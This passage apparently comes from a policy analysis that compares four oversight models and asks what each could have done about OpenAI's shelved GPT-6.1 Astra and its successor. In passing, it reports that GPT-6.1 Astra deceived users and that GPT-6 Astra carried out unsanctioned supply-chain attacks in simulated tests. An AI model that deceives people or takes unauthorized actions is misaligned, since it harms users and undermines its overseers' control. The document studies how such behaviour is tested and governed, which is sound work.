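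This is better evidence that outside testing can change a model than anything the UK AI Security Institute published about Claude Mythos Preview. But the versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the change added a second layer of protection rather than closing a gap open to ordinary users.

### What four bodies could have done in 50 days

Suppose that each of the four bodies had covered OpenAI that autumn and had worked as its designers intended.

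An ACRS-style committee would probably have written nothing about GPT-6.1 Astra, because it reviews applications and OpenAI would have had no reason to pursue one after shelving the model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the committee could have asked whether the new model was less deceptive than the shelved one, and its letter would have been public. But the letter would have come after the release, and the committee could not have made OpenAI wait for it. The ACRS took only 1.4 months to review the Hermes 2 test reactor after the staff finished their draft. Even if the staff had finished their own work by October 26, a review of that length starting then would have ended around December 8, three weeks after the release.

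A DNFSB-style board would have seen the most. Its inspectors would already have been inside the company and could have read the test logs for GPT-6.1 Astra in September, whether or not OpenAI meant to release it. A formal recommendation would have been too slow, because even if the board had sent a draft on September 28, the reply would not have been due until December 12 at the earliest. But the board could have written to OpenAI on September 29, requiring a briefing within two weeks on how the company measured deception and what it would change. The board could then have published its concerns before November 17. OpenAI would have had to give the briefing, but it could still have released the model the next day.

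California's Board of Frontier Models would have had no part in either decision, because SB 1047 gave it no access to test results and no vote on individual models. It would probably have been reviewing the state's first regulations and safety guidance in those weeks, since they were due on January 1, 2027. If the draft guidance had not covered models that deceive their users, the board could have refused to approve it, which might have affected models released in 2027.

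A testing institute could have measured the behavior itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had simulated unauthorized supply-chain attacks with GPT-6 Astra before that model came out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that another AI model simulated the environment, so no real system was at risk. The behavior is close to one of the faults Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra, so AISI already had a suitable test.

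The institute could use that test only on models that a company chose to provide. The week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the White House was asking the company to keep new models from the institute. The institute did test GPT-6.2 Astra, and its alignment findings appear in OpenAI's system card. The institute's separate paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), covers attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It came out on December 1, two weeks after customers could buy GPT-6.2 Astra.

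If OpenAI had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, none of the four could have stopped it. Only the DNFSB-style board would have had a right to see the evidence and to get an answer. Shelving the model also left the public with less information than releasing it would have, because SB 53 requires transparency reports only for released models. A drafter could require a short report whenever a developer abandons a finished frontier model for safety reasons, though a company might avoid this by citing a commercial reason.

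The table compares the four bodies as their statutes, bill or agreements define them, with notes where practice has differed.

| | ACRS-style committee | DNFSB-style board | Board of Frontier Models | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may it see? | What the applicant files and agency staff pass on | Sites, staff and records, by legal right; officials refused some requests in 2026 | Only the redacted documents that companies publish | Models that companies agree to provide |
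| What may it publish? | Its reports, which must be public except for classified passages | Recommendations, letters and inspectors' reports, except for protected information | The bill gives it no reporting role | Results, within its agreements; the US institute has stopped publishing research |
| Who must answer it? | Nobody by law; NRC staff reply by custom | The Secretary of Energy | Nobody, though the state agency needs its approval | Nobody |
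| What may it stop? | Nothing | Nothing | State regulations and guidance, but no model | Nothing |
| Who controls its members and money? | The NRC appoints members and funds the committee | The president nominates and the Senate confirms; Congress votes the budget | Whoever appoints a member can dismiss that member; the board sits in the governor's administration | The government appoints its leaders and sets its budget |
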